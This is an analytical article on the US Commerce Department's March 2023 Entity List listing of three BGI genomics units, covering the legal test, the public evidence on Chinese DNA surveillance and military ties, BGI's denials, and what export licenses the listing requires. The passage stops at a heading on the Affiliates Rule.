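# The March 2023 US Entity List additions of BGI Research and BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong)

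## The decision of March 2, 2023 and its legal standard

On March 2, 2023, the US Commerce Department added three units of the Chinese genomics company BGI Group to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which exports of US items need a license. The units are BGI Research, BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong) Co., Ltd. and Forensic Genomics International. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made the rule effective the same day and published it in the Federal Register on March 6 (BIS, 2023). BIS cited risks that the units' work with genetic data would contribute to state surveillance in China and that it would reach China's military programs. BGI disputes the decision.

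### BGI Group and the three units

BGI Group has its headquarters in Shenzhen, in southern China, and traces its work back to the Human Genome Project in 1999. Its business is based on DNA sequencing, which means reading the order of the four chemical bases in a stretch of DNA. Several of its subsidiaries and affiliates have confusingly similar names.

BGI Genomics, a publicly traded subsidiary founded in 2010, sells sequencing services and genetic tests to hospitals, research institutes and companies, according to EMIS's business-data profile *Bgi Genomics Co., Ltd. (China)*. MGI Tech makes sequencing machines. In 2013 BGI Group bought Complete Genomics, a sequencing company in Mountain View, California. MGI Tech lists the purchase among its own milestones, and the Wikipedia article *BGI Group* gives the price as $118 million. Complete Genomics now belongs to MGI Tech, which BGI spun out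 and listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange in 2022.

BGI Group and MGI Tech remained linked after the spin-off. Wang Jian, the co-founder and chairman of BGI Group, also chairs MGI Tech and owns 52% of its shares through two holding companies, according to *China, Biotechnology, and BGI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also tried to measure the Chinese state's stake, and found that state-linked and BGI-affiliated shareholders together control 57% of BGI through its publicly traded shares, and 69% of MGI Tech. Those totals combine government money with the insiders' own holdings, so they don't show how much the state controls. At MGI Tech, Wang's 52% leaves at most 48% for all other shareholders, including the state. CSET's stronger evidence of a state stake is its finding that several government guidance funds, which invest public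 and private money in line with Beijing's industrial policy, put capital directly into both companies. BGI Group maintains that the state neither owns nor controls any part of it.

The March 2023 rule lists none of these larger companies. BGI Group described the ownership of the three listed units in a statement on March 5, 2023. BGI Research is a scientific research organization that the parent funds. Its entry on the list includes the alias "BGI Genomics Institute", which is easy to confuse with the traded company BGI Genomics. Forensic Genomics International is a subsidiary of BGI Group, and its aliases, including BGI Forensic Technology (Shenzhen) and BGI Judicial, suggest DNA work for police and courts. BIS gave both units the same address, Building 11 of the Beishan Industrial Zone in Shenzhen.

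BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong) is a subsidiary of BGI Genomics, and its address is in an industrial estate in Tai Po, Hong Kong. According to a company profile on Patsnap, a research database, the wider BGI Tech Solutions business is a scientific partner for researchers. The profile says it was founded in 2012 and has laboratories in Hong Kong, Wuhan and Sacramento.

Early news reports gave conflicting counts of the BGI units added. AP (2023) wrote on March 3 of "two BGI units". Reuters corrected its story, and in the corrected version, *U.S. adds Chinese genetics company units to trade blacklist*, Alper and Shepardson (2023) report that the department added three BGI Group units, only one of which belongs to BGI Genomics. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists all three correctly in its client alert, *BIS Imposes Export Restrictions on BGI Group, the World's Largest Genomics Company* (2023). Some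 of the confusion may come from the department's listing of two other BGI units in 2020.

### What the government has to believe

The Entity List is a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Section 744.11 of the EAR, *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, sets the legal test for a listing. The test dates from a rule that BIS proposed in 2007 and brought into force on August 21, 2008 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). The government may list a foreign entity for its involvement, past or present, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or because there is a "significant risk" of such involvement. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe" that one of these applies, and they must base that belief on "specific and articulable facts".

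"Reasonable cause to believe" requires only a modest level of confidence. Officials need reasons for their belief, but they do not have to prove anything in court or show that the entity broke a law.

Officials must have "specific and articulable facts" about the entity, so a general distrust of Chinese biotechnology would not be enough. But section 744.11 does not require them to publish those facts, and in the BGI case BIS referred only to "information" without describing it.

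The clause about involvement covers past, present and possible future conduct. For future conduct, the risk must be "significant", which the section does not define or quantify. Under the text as it stood in December 2024, an entity may also pose a significant risk because of circumstances outside its control. The text's example is a host government that keeps blocking American inspections. A listing therefore need not imply bad intent by the company.

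The last element, activities contrary to national security or foreign policy interests, is the widest. Section 744.11 gives five examples: support for terrorism, military help to governments that sponsor terrorism, certain dealings in conventional weapons, obstruction of US officials' checks on how a buyer uses an item, and conduct that risks breaking the export rules. None of them resembles the collection of genetic data, but they are only examples. The government had by then been listing companies over human rights for more than three years, beginning in October 2019 with firms it linked to repression in Xinjiang, the northwestern Chinese region where most Uyghurs live.

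Whether the law allowed the Commerce Department to list companies over human rights was disputed until shortly before the BGI decision. Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, argued that the listing provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 tells the Secretary of Commerce to list parties over weapons, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure, but does not mention human rights. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in July 2022. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Circuit Judge Katsas (2022) relied on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take other action necessary to carry out the act, whose purposes, stated elsewhere in it, include protecting human rights.

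Twenty-six days after the BGI listing, on March 28, a BIS rule took effect that added the protection of human rights throughout the world to the foreign policy interests in section 744.11. In the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Additions to the Entity List* (2023), BIS said it was confirming a "longstanding position". Given the 2022 judgment, the order of events probably made no legal difference. The BGI decision also had a second ground, diversion to military programs, which is much closer to the provision that Changji Esquel accepted as valid.

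### A finding of risk, and an earlier finding of conduct

BIS gave two reasons for listing the three units. It wrote that their collection and analysis of genetic data carries a "significant risk of contributing to monitoring and surveillance" by the Chinese government, and that such surveillance has been used to repress ethnic minorities. It also wrote that their actions with genetic data present "a significant risk of diversion to China's military programs".

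In both sentences, BIS used the risk branch of the test. It said that the units collect and analyze genetic data and that harm may result. It presented the repression as fact, but attributed it to the Chinese government's surveillance. BIS did not write that any of the three had supplied data to the police or the army.

The department's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 37 to Entity List for Unsafeguarded Nuclear and Missile-Related Activities* (2023), was less careful than the rule. It lists the BGI units under the heading "Human Rights Violations", among six entities added "for violations of human rights". The sentence about BGI just below returns to "a significant risk". The legal basis of the listing depends on the wording of the rule.

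The department had already listed two other BGI units, Xinjiang Silk Road BGI and Beijing Liuhe BGI, on July 22, 2020, together with nine companies that it tied to forced labor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) reports the finding that the two BGI units were enabling activities contrary to US foreign policy interests by "conducting genetic analyses used to further the repression of Muslim minority groups" in Xinjiang. The government specified the alleged conduct, its use, the victims and the place, but did not mention the military.

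BGI Group (2020) responded that Xinjiang Silk Road BGI, established in November 2016, had not carried out any actual business. It also said that Beijing Liuhe BGI sold Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads DNA one short fragment at a time, to scientists doing basic research. BIS's and BGI's accounts of the Xinjiang unit cannot both be right, since a company with no business cannot have conducted genetic analyses. Neither the BIS rule nor the BGI statement included evidence.

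The allegation in the 2023 finding is therefore weaker, because it requires no proof of past misuse. But the finding has a wider reach, covering the group's research institute and an international sequencing business instead of two little-known local units.

### The other entities in the rule

The BGI units were a small part of the 37 entities that the rule added on various grounds. The rule has 38 entries because one refrigeration company appears under both China and Pakistan. Twenty-eight of the entries are under China. The 37 entities are grouped below by the grounds that BIS gave.

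| Ground | Entities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missile programs and unsafeguarded nuclear activities | 14 | Rayscience Optoelectronics, Dynamic Engineers |
| Support for China's military modernization | 8 | Inspur Group, Loongson Technology |
| Supplying, or trying to supply, a sanctioned Iranian entity | 6 | Jotrin Electronics, Galaxy Electronics |
| Risks from the collection and analysis of genetic data | 3 | The three BGI units |
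| Surveillance equipment and services for Burma's military regime | 3 | FISCA Security & Communication |
| Contributions to Russia's military or defense industry | 3 | DMT Electronics |

BIS described nearly all of the others by what they had done. It listed Inspur, a cloud computing firm, for "acquiring and attempting to acquire" US-origin items in support of China's military modernization, which is an ordinary concern for an export control office. The BGI finding concerns genetic data, and BIS did not say in it that the units had misused any US item.

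The Burmese listings are the closest parallel to BGI's because they also concern surveillance and human rights. Burma's Ministry of Transport and Communications and two companies went on the list "for providing surveillance equipment and services" to the military regime, which used them to track and identify people. That finding identifies the supplier, the customer and the abuse. Of the six grounds in the table, only the one for BGI is based on risk alone.

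### Who decides, and how a company gets off the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafts and publishes the rules, but the End-User Review Committee decides which entities to add. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member department may propose an addition. The committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to postpone the vote.

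Adding an entity takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing the terms of its entry takes a unanimous vote. When the Treasury is not taking part, three departments can add a company over the objection of the fourth, and any one of the four can then block its removal. However, a department that loses a vote may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. In the March 2023 rule, BIS did not give a vote count for the BGI units or name the department that had proposed them.

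BIS did not have to warn BGI or ask for comments before the listing. Agencies publish most US regulations in draft first, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control rules from advance notice, public comment and any required delay before they take effect. A company's first formal chance to object comes after it is listed.

A listed party can then write to the committee's chair to explain why its entry should be removed or changed. The chair passes the request to the member departments, which vote on it under the same deadline and unanimity rule. A Commerce official sends the answer, and the regulations allow no further appeal within the department. The committee also reviews the whole list on its own initiative, once a year according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, last checked on August 6, 2026, has the same terms.

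Under Section 744.11, BIS may remove an entity from the list if it has stopped the activities in question and is unlikely to resume them, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. A company that the government has accused of shipping parts to a missile program can at least try to show that the shipments ended. The second ground fits the BGI units better, but it is harder to argue because the risk comes from collecting and analyzing genetic data, which is much of what a genomics business does. If part of the risk also comes from what the Chinese government might demand of them, they cannot remove that part themselves.

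Court rulings give little guidance on this standard. Changji Esquel, which the department had listed in the same July 2020 rule as the two earlier BGI units, also argued that the government had shown no "specific and articulable facts" against it. Congress has barred the ordinary challenge to agency decisions in this field, so the company could only claim that the department had plainly exceeded its powers. On such a claim, Judge Katsas wrote, a court has "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". The court did not examine whether the department had the required facts. It ruled only on a request for a preliminary injunction and did not settle the company's due process claim, which the company had not used to support that request.

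## The stated reasons, the evidence and the replies

BIS explained the listing of the three BGI units in two sentences and published no facts in support of either. Written out as steps, the surveillance argument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) comes to this:

1. The three units collect and analyze genetic data.
2. The Chinese government can obtain the data or use the units' services.
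3. The government has used surveillance to repress ethnic minorities.
4. There is therefore a significant risk that the units' work will contribute to such surveillance.

BIS did not write the step about government access into the rule, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The military argument is that the units collect and analyze genetic data, and that their work could be diverted to China's military programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its press release of the diversion of "such information", so the worry is that the military will get genetic data, not American laboratory equipment. This argument also has the unstated premises that the military can get the data and has a use for it.

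Nobody disputes that the listed units' business is working with genetic data. There is also a good deal of public evidence on police DNA collection, Chinese law and BGI Group's work with military hospitals. But that evidence ties only one of the listed units, Forensic Genomics International, to the police. The surveillance case against BGI Research and BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong) depends on Chinese law, evidence about the wider group, or information that BIS has not disclosed.

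### How police identify people they have never sampled

A forensic DNA profile contains far less information than a genome. It records how many times certain short sequences repeat at a fixed set of places on the chromosomes. The counts vary between people, so a profile that covers enough places is close to unique. Police make a profile from blood or saliva left at a scene and search the database for the same counts, which identifies the person if their profile is in it.

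Y-STR profiles, which record repeated DNA sequences on the male (Y) chromosome, let police trace men whose own profiles are not in the database. The Y chromosome passes from father to son almost unchanged, so a man shares his profile with his father, his brothers and even third cousins in the male line. Because a match alone identifies only a group of related men, Chinese police also draw up family trees, which they use to get from the match to a surname and then to the men on the tree.

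Police in Henan province sampled the DNA of 5.3 million men between 2014 and 2016, according to *Inside China's DNA dragnet*, a June 2020 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. They sampled only about 10% of the province's males, but combined with family trees, the samples gave police genetic coverage of 98.71% of the male population.

A related method works for women too. The Australian Federal Police (2023) describe looking for people who share segments of identical DNA with an unknown person, then building family trees to connect them. They search data that the relatives uploaded themselves to sites whose terms allow police matching. The method needs data on much more of the genome than a police profile contains, and sequencing companies like BGI produce such data.

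### What Chinese police have collected

The evidence that the Chinese state collects DNA on a huge scale is strong. According to ASPI, the authorities took biometric samples from nearly all of Tibet's 3 million residents from 2013, under the guise of free medical check-ups. In 2016 they began a similar program in Xinjiang, which took data from nearly all of the region's 23 million people. In late 2017 the police extended collection to men and boys across the country.

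ASPI drew on more than 700 public documents, including police tenders and social media posts. It documented hundreds of rounds of DNA collection in 22 of China's 31 administrative regions. In one round, police in a Fujian township took over 1,500 samples from kindergarten and elementary school pupils. ASPI estimated that 35 to 70 million men and boys had been targeted nationwide since late 2017.

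The size of the police database is also uncertain, because the authorities are secretive about it. Citizen Lab's *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region* (2022) gives 68 million samples as of 2018, and ASPI estimated 100 to 140 million profiles in 2020. Yves Moreau, a professor at the University of Leuven in Belgium who has studied DNA profiling in Xinjiang, puts it at over 150 million profiles in his *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026). The US national database has about 20 million, so the Chinese database is nearly twice as large relative to population.

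It is less clear how much the DNA itself has added to repression. ASPI reports that police in Xinjiang and Tibet linked DNA to photographs, voiceprints and iris scans in personal files. It also cites leaked documents showing that officials in Xinjiang kept information on detainees' relatives and made release depend on how those relatives behaved. A database that connects relatives would suit such a system. But ASPI says only how the national male database is likely to affect dissidents' families. This gap doesn't undermine BIS's premise, which refers to surveillance in general and not only to DNA.

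China's foreign ministry has denied that the check-ups of Uyghurs collected biological information such as DNA. The denial contradicts ASPI's account of Xinjiang but does not address the collection elsewhere in China, which local police publicized themselves.

### The evidence on the listed units

Forensic Genomics International has worked directly for the police. In August 2018 it signed a strategic partnership agreement with the Public Security Bureau of Xi'an, in central China, and ASPI found that the company had worked with other police bureaus to build Y-STR databases for the national program. *Genomic surveillance* (2020), ASPI's summary in The Strategist, lists it among companies that sold Y-STR test kits or databases to local police.

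That evidence was public before the listing, but it did not concern Xinjiang in particular. In April 2026, Moreau wrote that he had confirmed BGI's involvement in forensic DNA profiling in Xinjiang through Forensic Genomics International. He added that BGI did not appear to be among the top suppliers there, and that two US companies, Thermo Fisher Scientific and Promega, and several Chinese ones seemed at least as important. He did not set out the documents behind the finding.

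BGI's denials do not fit this evidence well. Responding to the July 2020 listing of two other units, BGI (2020) said that the group "does not provide gene technology for the surveillance of Uighurs". Forensic profiling in Xinjiang could in principle be ordinary criminal casework, but casework is hard to separate from surveillance in a region where the authorities took data from nearly everyone. In March 2023, BGI Group said that all its services and research are for "civilian and scientific purposes". That addresses the military charge but does not rule out work for the police, who are civilian customers.

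The closest evidence for BGI Research comes from scientific studies. In a July 2021 investigation of BGI's prenatal test, Reuters found that BGI researchers had reused data from 141,000 tests for a 2018 paper in the journal *Cell*. The paper traced genetic differences between Han Chinese and minorities including Uyghurs and Tibetans. Other Chinese researchers later used the data to study how Uyghurs respond to drugs. Global News carries the Reuters investigation in full as *Chinese gene company using prenatal tests to harvest data*.

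This work is population genetics, and Reuters did not report that the police had used it. It may still be connected to policing. According to ASPI, Chinese scientists claim they can tell whether an unknown sample comes from a Uyghur or a Tibetan, which requires reference data on how the groups differ. Reuters also attributed the work to BGI as a whole, so it is an inference that BGI Research, the group's research organization, carried it out.

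BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong) is the hardest of the three to connect to the stated risks. One Polish woman told Reuters she had signed a form agreeing to have her prenatal sample sent to Hong Kong, but Reuters did not name the laboratory. Neither Reuters nor Moreau linked this unit to police work.

### Does private ownership answer the concern?

In March 2023, BGI Group replied mainly by denying that the state owned or controlled it. Two years earlier it had gone further, saying in Global Times' *Gene firm refutes accusations of ties to Chinese military* (2021) that it had no government capital at all. That conflicts with Reuters' finding that the Shenzhen city government and Beijing's largest state investment vehicle took stakes in BGI in 2014, and with the government guidance funds that CSET traced. The narrower claim that the state does not control BGI may still be true.

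But ownership matters little, because Chinese law gives the state access to private companies too. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer, told Reuters that a 2017 law requires all Chinese organizations to assist national intelligence efforts. ASPI reports that Article 16 of China's 2019 regulations on human genetic resources lets the state use public and private researchers' DNA datasets for public health, national security and the public interest. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data* describes a draft rule that would require researchers to deposit data in a state-run gene bank before disclosing it abroad.

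Legal limits on the state offer little reassurance either. China's criminal procedure law allows police to take blood samples only from victims and suspects, but ASPI found that police had taken samples from schoolchildren.

Some of BGI's replies do address access. It told Reuters that it had never provided data from its prenatal tests to the Chinese authorities for national security or defense purposes, and that nobody had asked it to. Reuters found no evidence that BGI had violated patient privacy agreements or regulations, but the policy on the test's website in 2021 allowed BGI to share data "directly relevant to national security or national defense security" in China. Even if BGI's denial is true, it covers only past conduct and does not settle claims about future risk.

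BGI also told Reuters that it never has access to identifiable personal data. Moreau points out that researchers have re-identified people from their genome sequence alone, so removing the name doesn't make a genome anonymous. One of BGI's own studies also raises doubt about the company's claim. Its researchers re-analyzed 1.93 million prenatal tests and found 542 women with anomalies that could indicate cancer. People connected with the research then contacted those women, so somebody, perhaps at the women's clinics, must have been able to match a sample number to a person.

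BGI has given conflicting accounts of where foreign women's data is stored. According to IAPP's *Chinese company turns back women's health data claims*, the company denied in a statement that a gene bank on the Chinese mainland held such data. But Reuters reported that BGI had confirmed storing foreign women's data in China's government-funded gene database. Reuters also found online records of at least 500 women, including customers from Slovenia and Spain, in the China National GeneBank, which BGI runs in Shenzhen.

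Moreau reproduces photographs taken at the GeneBank in May 2017 of a screen showing 1.99 million samples in the "global" prenatal database and 1.77 million in the Chinese one. If the global total includes the Chinese samples, about 220,000 came from elsewhere. Moreau thinks the displayed total strongly suggests that researchers in mainland China had access to the foreign records, though it does not prove that staff could open them. He considers the privacy risk of BGI's sequencing services "irreducible and unacceptable".

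I find the state-access premise convincing as a general claim.

This argument applies equally to every genomics company in China, so it cannot explain why BIS chose these three units. The legal test requires facts about the particular entity. The police contracts provide these for Forensic Genomics International, but the public evidence contains nothing equivalent for the other two.

In March 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal panel led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that BGI might be gathering DNA data around the world for the Chinese government's databases, "wittingly or unwittingly" (The Wire China, *Jolly Gene Giant*, 2021). The panel also called BGI "the biotechnology equivalent of Huawei", the Chinese telecommunications company. Its warning mainly concerned foreigners' data, whereas BIS wrote about minorities in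 China. Moreau has seen no substantial evidence that the Chinese authorities collect foreigners' DNA profiles for policing or mass surveillance.

### The military argument

Most of the public evidence of BGI's military links comes from two Reuters investigations in 2021. For the January report, *China gene firm providing worldwide COVID tests worked with Chinese military*, Needham (2021) reviewed more than 40 public documents and research papers. Several concerned altitude sickness, which matters to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) because it has troops on the Tibetan plateau. BGI's founders Yang Huanming and Wang Jian co-wrote a January 2020 study of monkeys' brains at high altitude, which the PLA funded as one of its "key projects". Needham also found a dozen patents that BGI held jointly with military institutions, and four BGI researchers with joint posts at the National University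 of Defense Technology, which runs the Tianhe-2 supercomputer.

BGI replied that the collaborations were for academic purposes only and that it used Tianhe-2 on a commercial basis. The first reply is not very reassuring, since an academic study of altitude sickness can still be useful to an army, and the army paid for this one. The second reply is stronger. Moreau makes the same point by noting that academic and commercial researchers use supercomputers at US national laboratories without joining the nuclear weapons programs there.

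The July investigation covered the prenatal test, sold as NIFTY, which more than 8 million women had taken. The test sequences DNA in the mother's blood to look for conditions such as Down's syndrome in the fetus. Reuters found that BGI and the PLA had worked on at least a dozen joint studies of the tests since 2010, including a trial on 3,000 women at the PLA General Hospital in Beijing that began in April 2011. It also found that BGI had worked with the same hospital on genes linked to hearing loss, while the hospital was researching treatments for soldiers deafened in weapons training.

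Reuters concluded that BGI had developed the tests in collaboration with the military. BGI denied this, and Moreau calls similar wording "a stretch". The trial shows that a military hospital helped test the product on its patients, but it does not show that BGI designed the product for the army.

Some later accounts went beyond what Reuters had found. Fierce Biotech's *BGI Genomics accused of partnering with Chinese military to harvest DNA data* attributed to Reuters the claim that BGI was sharing data from millions of women around the world with military researchers. Reuters had documented joint studies, some of them using data from women tested at a military university's clinic, but no transfer on that scale. CSET's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts* inferred from the January report that BGI was likely giving the military access to foreign genetic data, although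 Needham had written that the documents neither supported nor contradicted the US suspicion that China was gathering such data. In Deng's *BGI denies it shared genetic data of pregnant women with China's military*, the company replies that it provides only testing technology in its scientific collaborations.

Moreau tried to measure the relationship by searching Web of Science, a database of scientific literature. He found PLA co-authors on 25 of 6,935 research articles involving BGI, or about 0.4%. Most were ordinary medical research with military hospitals, and only two, both on high-altitude adaptation, worried him. He concluded that this was not evidence of a large-scale, structured collaboration.

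His count is a useful corrective, but it leaves out patents and unpublished work, and a small share of a very large output can still include something of military value. BIS had to show a significant risk of diversion, which could come from a single project. The altitude research gives that claim some support. But for Forensic Genomics International and BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong), the military ground has almost no public support, because Reuters and Moreau both write about BGI as a group and their findings on the military do not identify either unit.

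### Reactions in March 2023

BGI Group said on March 5 that "misinformation" might have affected the decision and offered to clarify. It did not identify any error, though it could hardly do so when BIS had not disclosed its information. News reports supplied some of what was missing. The Taipei Times (2023), for example, cited Reuters' earlier findings in its story on the listing, but BIS had not said that it relied on them.

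The Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, welcomed the decision on March 7. In *UHRP Welcomes New Sanctions on Chinese DNA Company BGI for Targeting Uyghurs* (2023), the group wrote that the government had listed the units for their role in facilitating abuses against Uyghurs, though BIS had found only a risk. The group also noted that in December 2022 it had applauded a bill in Congress on human rights sanctions that covered BGI and three Chinese surveillance companies.

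Specialists had differed over BGI well before the listing. Elsa Kania, an expert on Chinese military innovation, told Needham that BGI's pattern of military collaboration was a "reasonable concern to raise". But she told The Wire China that she worried less about BGI than about the lack of a coherent US framework for protecting genetic data. Abigail Coplin, a sociologist at Vassar College, thought the reason to keep American data from BGI was mainly economic, because diverse genetic data would make Chinese companies stronger competitors in medicine.

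WRAL TechWire's *China-based genetics giant disputes US allegations of human rights, data abuses* (2023) reports that the Chinese government accused Washington on March 3 of improperly attacking Chinese companies. The accusation is that the security reasons are a pretext, and this suspicion has some history. When BGI bid for Complete Genomics in 2012, its American rival Illumina, which also wanted the company, portrayed BGI as an untrustworthy agent of the Chinese state. However, that episode is not evidence of why BIS acted eleven years later, and Forensic Genomics International's work for the police would be real even if the motive were commercial.

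## What the listing forbids and what it leaves allowed

The listing requires anyone, in any country, to get a license from BIS before sending any of the three BGI units an "item subject to the EAR". That term covers much, but not all, of what a genomics company exchanges with its partners. The listing does not ban all dealings with the units or freeze their property.

### Items, exports and the license terms

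An item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which in export law means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* makes all items in the United States subject to the EAR, even goods in transit between two other countries, along with all US-origin items wherever they are. The rules also cover foreign-made products with enough restricted US content, and some foreign products made directly from US technology. Ordinary products that aren't on the department's control list fall into a leftover category called EAR99, but they still need a license if they are going to the BGI units.

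An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within one foreign country. For example, a Shenzhen company that lawfully bought a US centrifuge would need a license to pass it to BGI Research, also in Shenzhen, because that would be an in-country transfer.

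The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the same terms for all three units. Every item subject to the EAR needs a license, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, except for two categories that it reviews case by case. The first is items "necessary to detect, identify and treat infectious disease". The second is a short list of safety equipment, identified by control code. It covers detectors for explosives and for chemical, biological and radioactive agents; civilian protective gear; some related software and technology; and everyday medical supplies such as surgical masks and gloves.

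Under case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not start from a presumption of denial, but the exporter must still apply for a license and BIS may still refuse. Exporters also cannot use license exceptions, which allow some other shipments without an application, because BIS makes almost none available for listed parties and none for these units.

The infectious disease exception may be hard to apply, because the same reagents can be used to sequence a virus's genome or a pregnant woman's. BIS did not explain in the rule what makes an item "necessary". An exporter supplying reagents for BGI's prenatal test would probably face the presumption of denial, since the test screens for Down's syndrome, which is not an infectious disease.

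The BGI entries do not have the "footnote 4" that BIS gave Inspur and five other entities in the same rule. That footnote extends the license requirement to certain products that foreign factories make with US electronics, computing or telecommunications technology, even if the products contain no US parts. A foreign-made chip could still need a license to reach BGI under other rules, depending on the kind of chip and the country it is going to.

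### Samples, protocols and papers

A US university would need a license to send DNA samples to BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong) for sequencing. The samples are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States, and mailing them is an export. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its client alert on the listing, counts biological material as an item and predicts that shipments of samples for sequencing will dwindle. The university would still need a license if it sent the samples through a broker, because the requirement applies whenever a listed unit is a party to the transaction, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts purchasers, forwarding agents, final recipients and end users as parties. BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial unless the samples fell under the infectious disease exception.

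A Polish clinic needs no US license to send a Polish patient's blood to the same laboratory, because the blood has never been in the United States and isn't of US origin. If the collection tubes are American-made, the clinic would in principle need a license for the tubes.

Ropes & Gray advised universities that emails, video calls and downloads count as exports if they disclose technology to a listed entity. A laboratory tour can also be an export if a visiting BGI Research scientist can learn controlled know-how by looking at the equipment.

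A researcher in Boston who wants to email an unpublished sequencing protocol to BGI Research may need a license, depending mainly on whether the researcher intends to publish the protocol. Know-how that comes out of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, is not subject to the EAR if the scientists intend to publish it and are free to do so. If the laboratory means to keep the protocol secret, or a sponsor has restricted its publication, the researcher needs a license. The exclusion also does not cover restricted know-how that goes into the research, so a researcher who copies pages from a manufacturer's confidential manual into the protocol cannot send those pages freely, even if the results of the experiment will be public.

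Writing a paper together is mostly safe. A manuscript or dataset that an author sends to a co-author already counts as published, provided the author intends to make it public if a journal accepts it. Both sides can also use public databases, because information that anyone can obtain is outside the EAR. But these exclusions cover only information and software, so the Boston laboratory needs a license to mail its co-authors a vial of enzyme for the experiments.

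A German dealer that sells US-made reagents to BGI Research needs a license as well. The reagents remain subject to the EAR in Germany, and sending them to China is a reexport. If the dealer knows that a Chinese trading company is buying them for BGI Research, BGI Research is the end user and the dealer still needs a license. If the trading company buys them for stock and later sells them to BGI Research, that sale is an in-country transfer, and the trading company needs a license.

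A US customer who only receives something from a listed unit is not exporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Guidance* confirms that US companies may deal with listed entities, although it treats any transaction with one as a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for extra care. The Entity List therefore allows a laboratory to receive a file of sequencing results or buy a BGI product. Import and procurement bans come under other laws. But the customer often has to send something as well. Ordering sequencing usually means supplying the samples, and returning a faulty instrument to the listed unit for repair is an export.

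### The 25 percent threshold

A foreign-made instrument with US parts is generally outside the EAR when shipped to China if "controlled" US content makes up 25% or less of its value. This 25% allowance does not apply to some products, including certain high-performance computers.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, the seller counts US parts as "controlled" only if they would need a license when shipped separately to the destination country. The seller must ignore Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List, so the test is whether a part would need a license for China in general, not for BGI Research. An ordinary US pump that most Chinese buyers can get without a license therefore does not count as controlled, even though anyone sending the same pump by itself to BGI Research would need a license.

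Take a German-made sequencing instrument that sells for $100,000 and contains $40,000 of US parts. A $10,000 laser would need a license for China, and the other $30,000 of parts would not. The controlled share is:

$10,000 ÷ $100,000 × 100 = 10%

The German company can sell the instrument to BGI Research without a US license, even though 40% of its value is American. If the controlled parts were worth $25,000, their share would be exactly 25% and the instrument would still be exempt. At $26,000, the whole instrument would be subject to the EAR, and BIS would review a license application under a presumption of denial.

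The 25% allowance covers only parts shipped with the instrument. If the German company sends a US-made replacement laser a year later, it is reexporting a US item and needs a license, whatever the laser's share of the instrument's original price. The allowance also doesn't cover US software that the company supplies separately.

The listing also makes it harder to maintain equipment that the BGI units already owned in March 2023. It does not require them to return that equipment, and BIS let shipments already on their way under actual orders on March 2 continue. But new US parts and supplies need a license. A provision that BIS added in December 2024 also requires a license for US software keys, including renewals, even if the original sale of the software needed no license.

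### Which BGI company is the customer?

BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and the BGI group's parent company are legally separate from the listed units and are not on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that a listing does not in itself cover a listed party's subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. A US supplier can therefore ship reagents to BGI Genomics without an Entity List license, though some products need a license for any buyer in China. The supplier cannot avoid the license requirement for BGI Research by selling to it through BGI Genomics or an unrelated company. A branch that is not a separate legal entity counts as part of the listed company.

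Sellers can find it difficult to tell from an order which BGI company is buying. BGI Research's listed address, Building 11, is also the group's contact address. An order from "BGI Genomics" at that address could come from the public company of that name, which is not on the Entity List, or from BGI Research under its alias, "BGI Genomics Institute".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats an address shared with a listed party as a red flag (*Entity List FAQs*, 2025), and does the same for a name that nearly matches a listed one. A red flag requires the exporter to investigate, but it does not make the sale illegal. BIS can now list an address itself, which restricts every company using it, but the BGI entries give Building 11 only as the location of named units. A listed unit stays restricted wherever it is, so a different address does not clear a buyer.

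Ropes & Gray advises suppliers of unlisted BGI companies to check that the goods are not going on to a listed unit and that the buyer is a separate legal entity, not a branch or division of a listed unit. The second check alone is not enough, since a separate legal entity can still forward the goods to a listed unit.

Civil liability is strict, meaning that the government does not have to show that an exporter intended to break the rules or was careless. A researcher who sends a reagent to the wrong BGI company by mistake may be liable, and so may the researcher's employer. This applies to foreigners as well as Americans.

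The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act against a suspected front without listing it. Under *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, BIS may notify a particular exporter that it needs a license to supply a certain company because of an unacceptable risk that the company is acting for a listed party.

### The suspended Affiliates Rule

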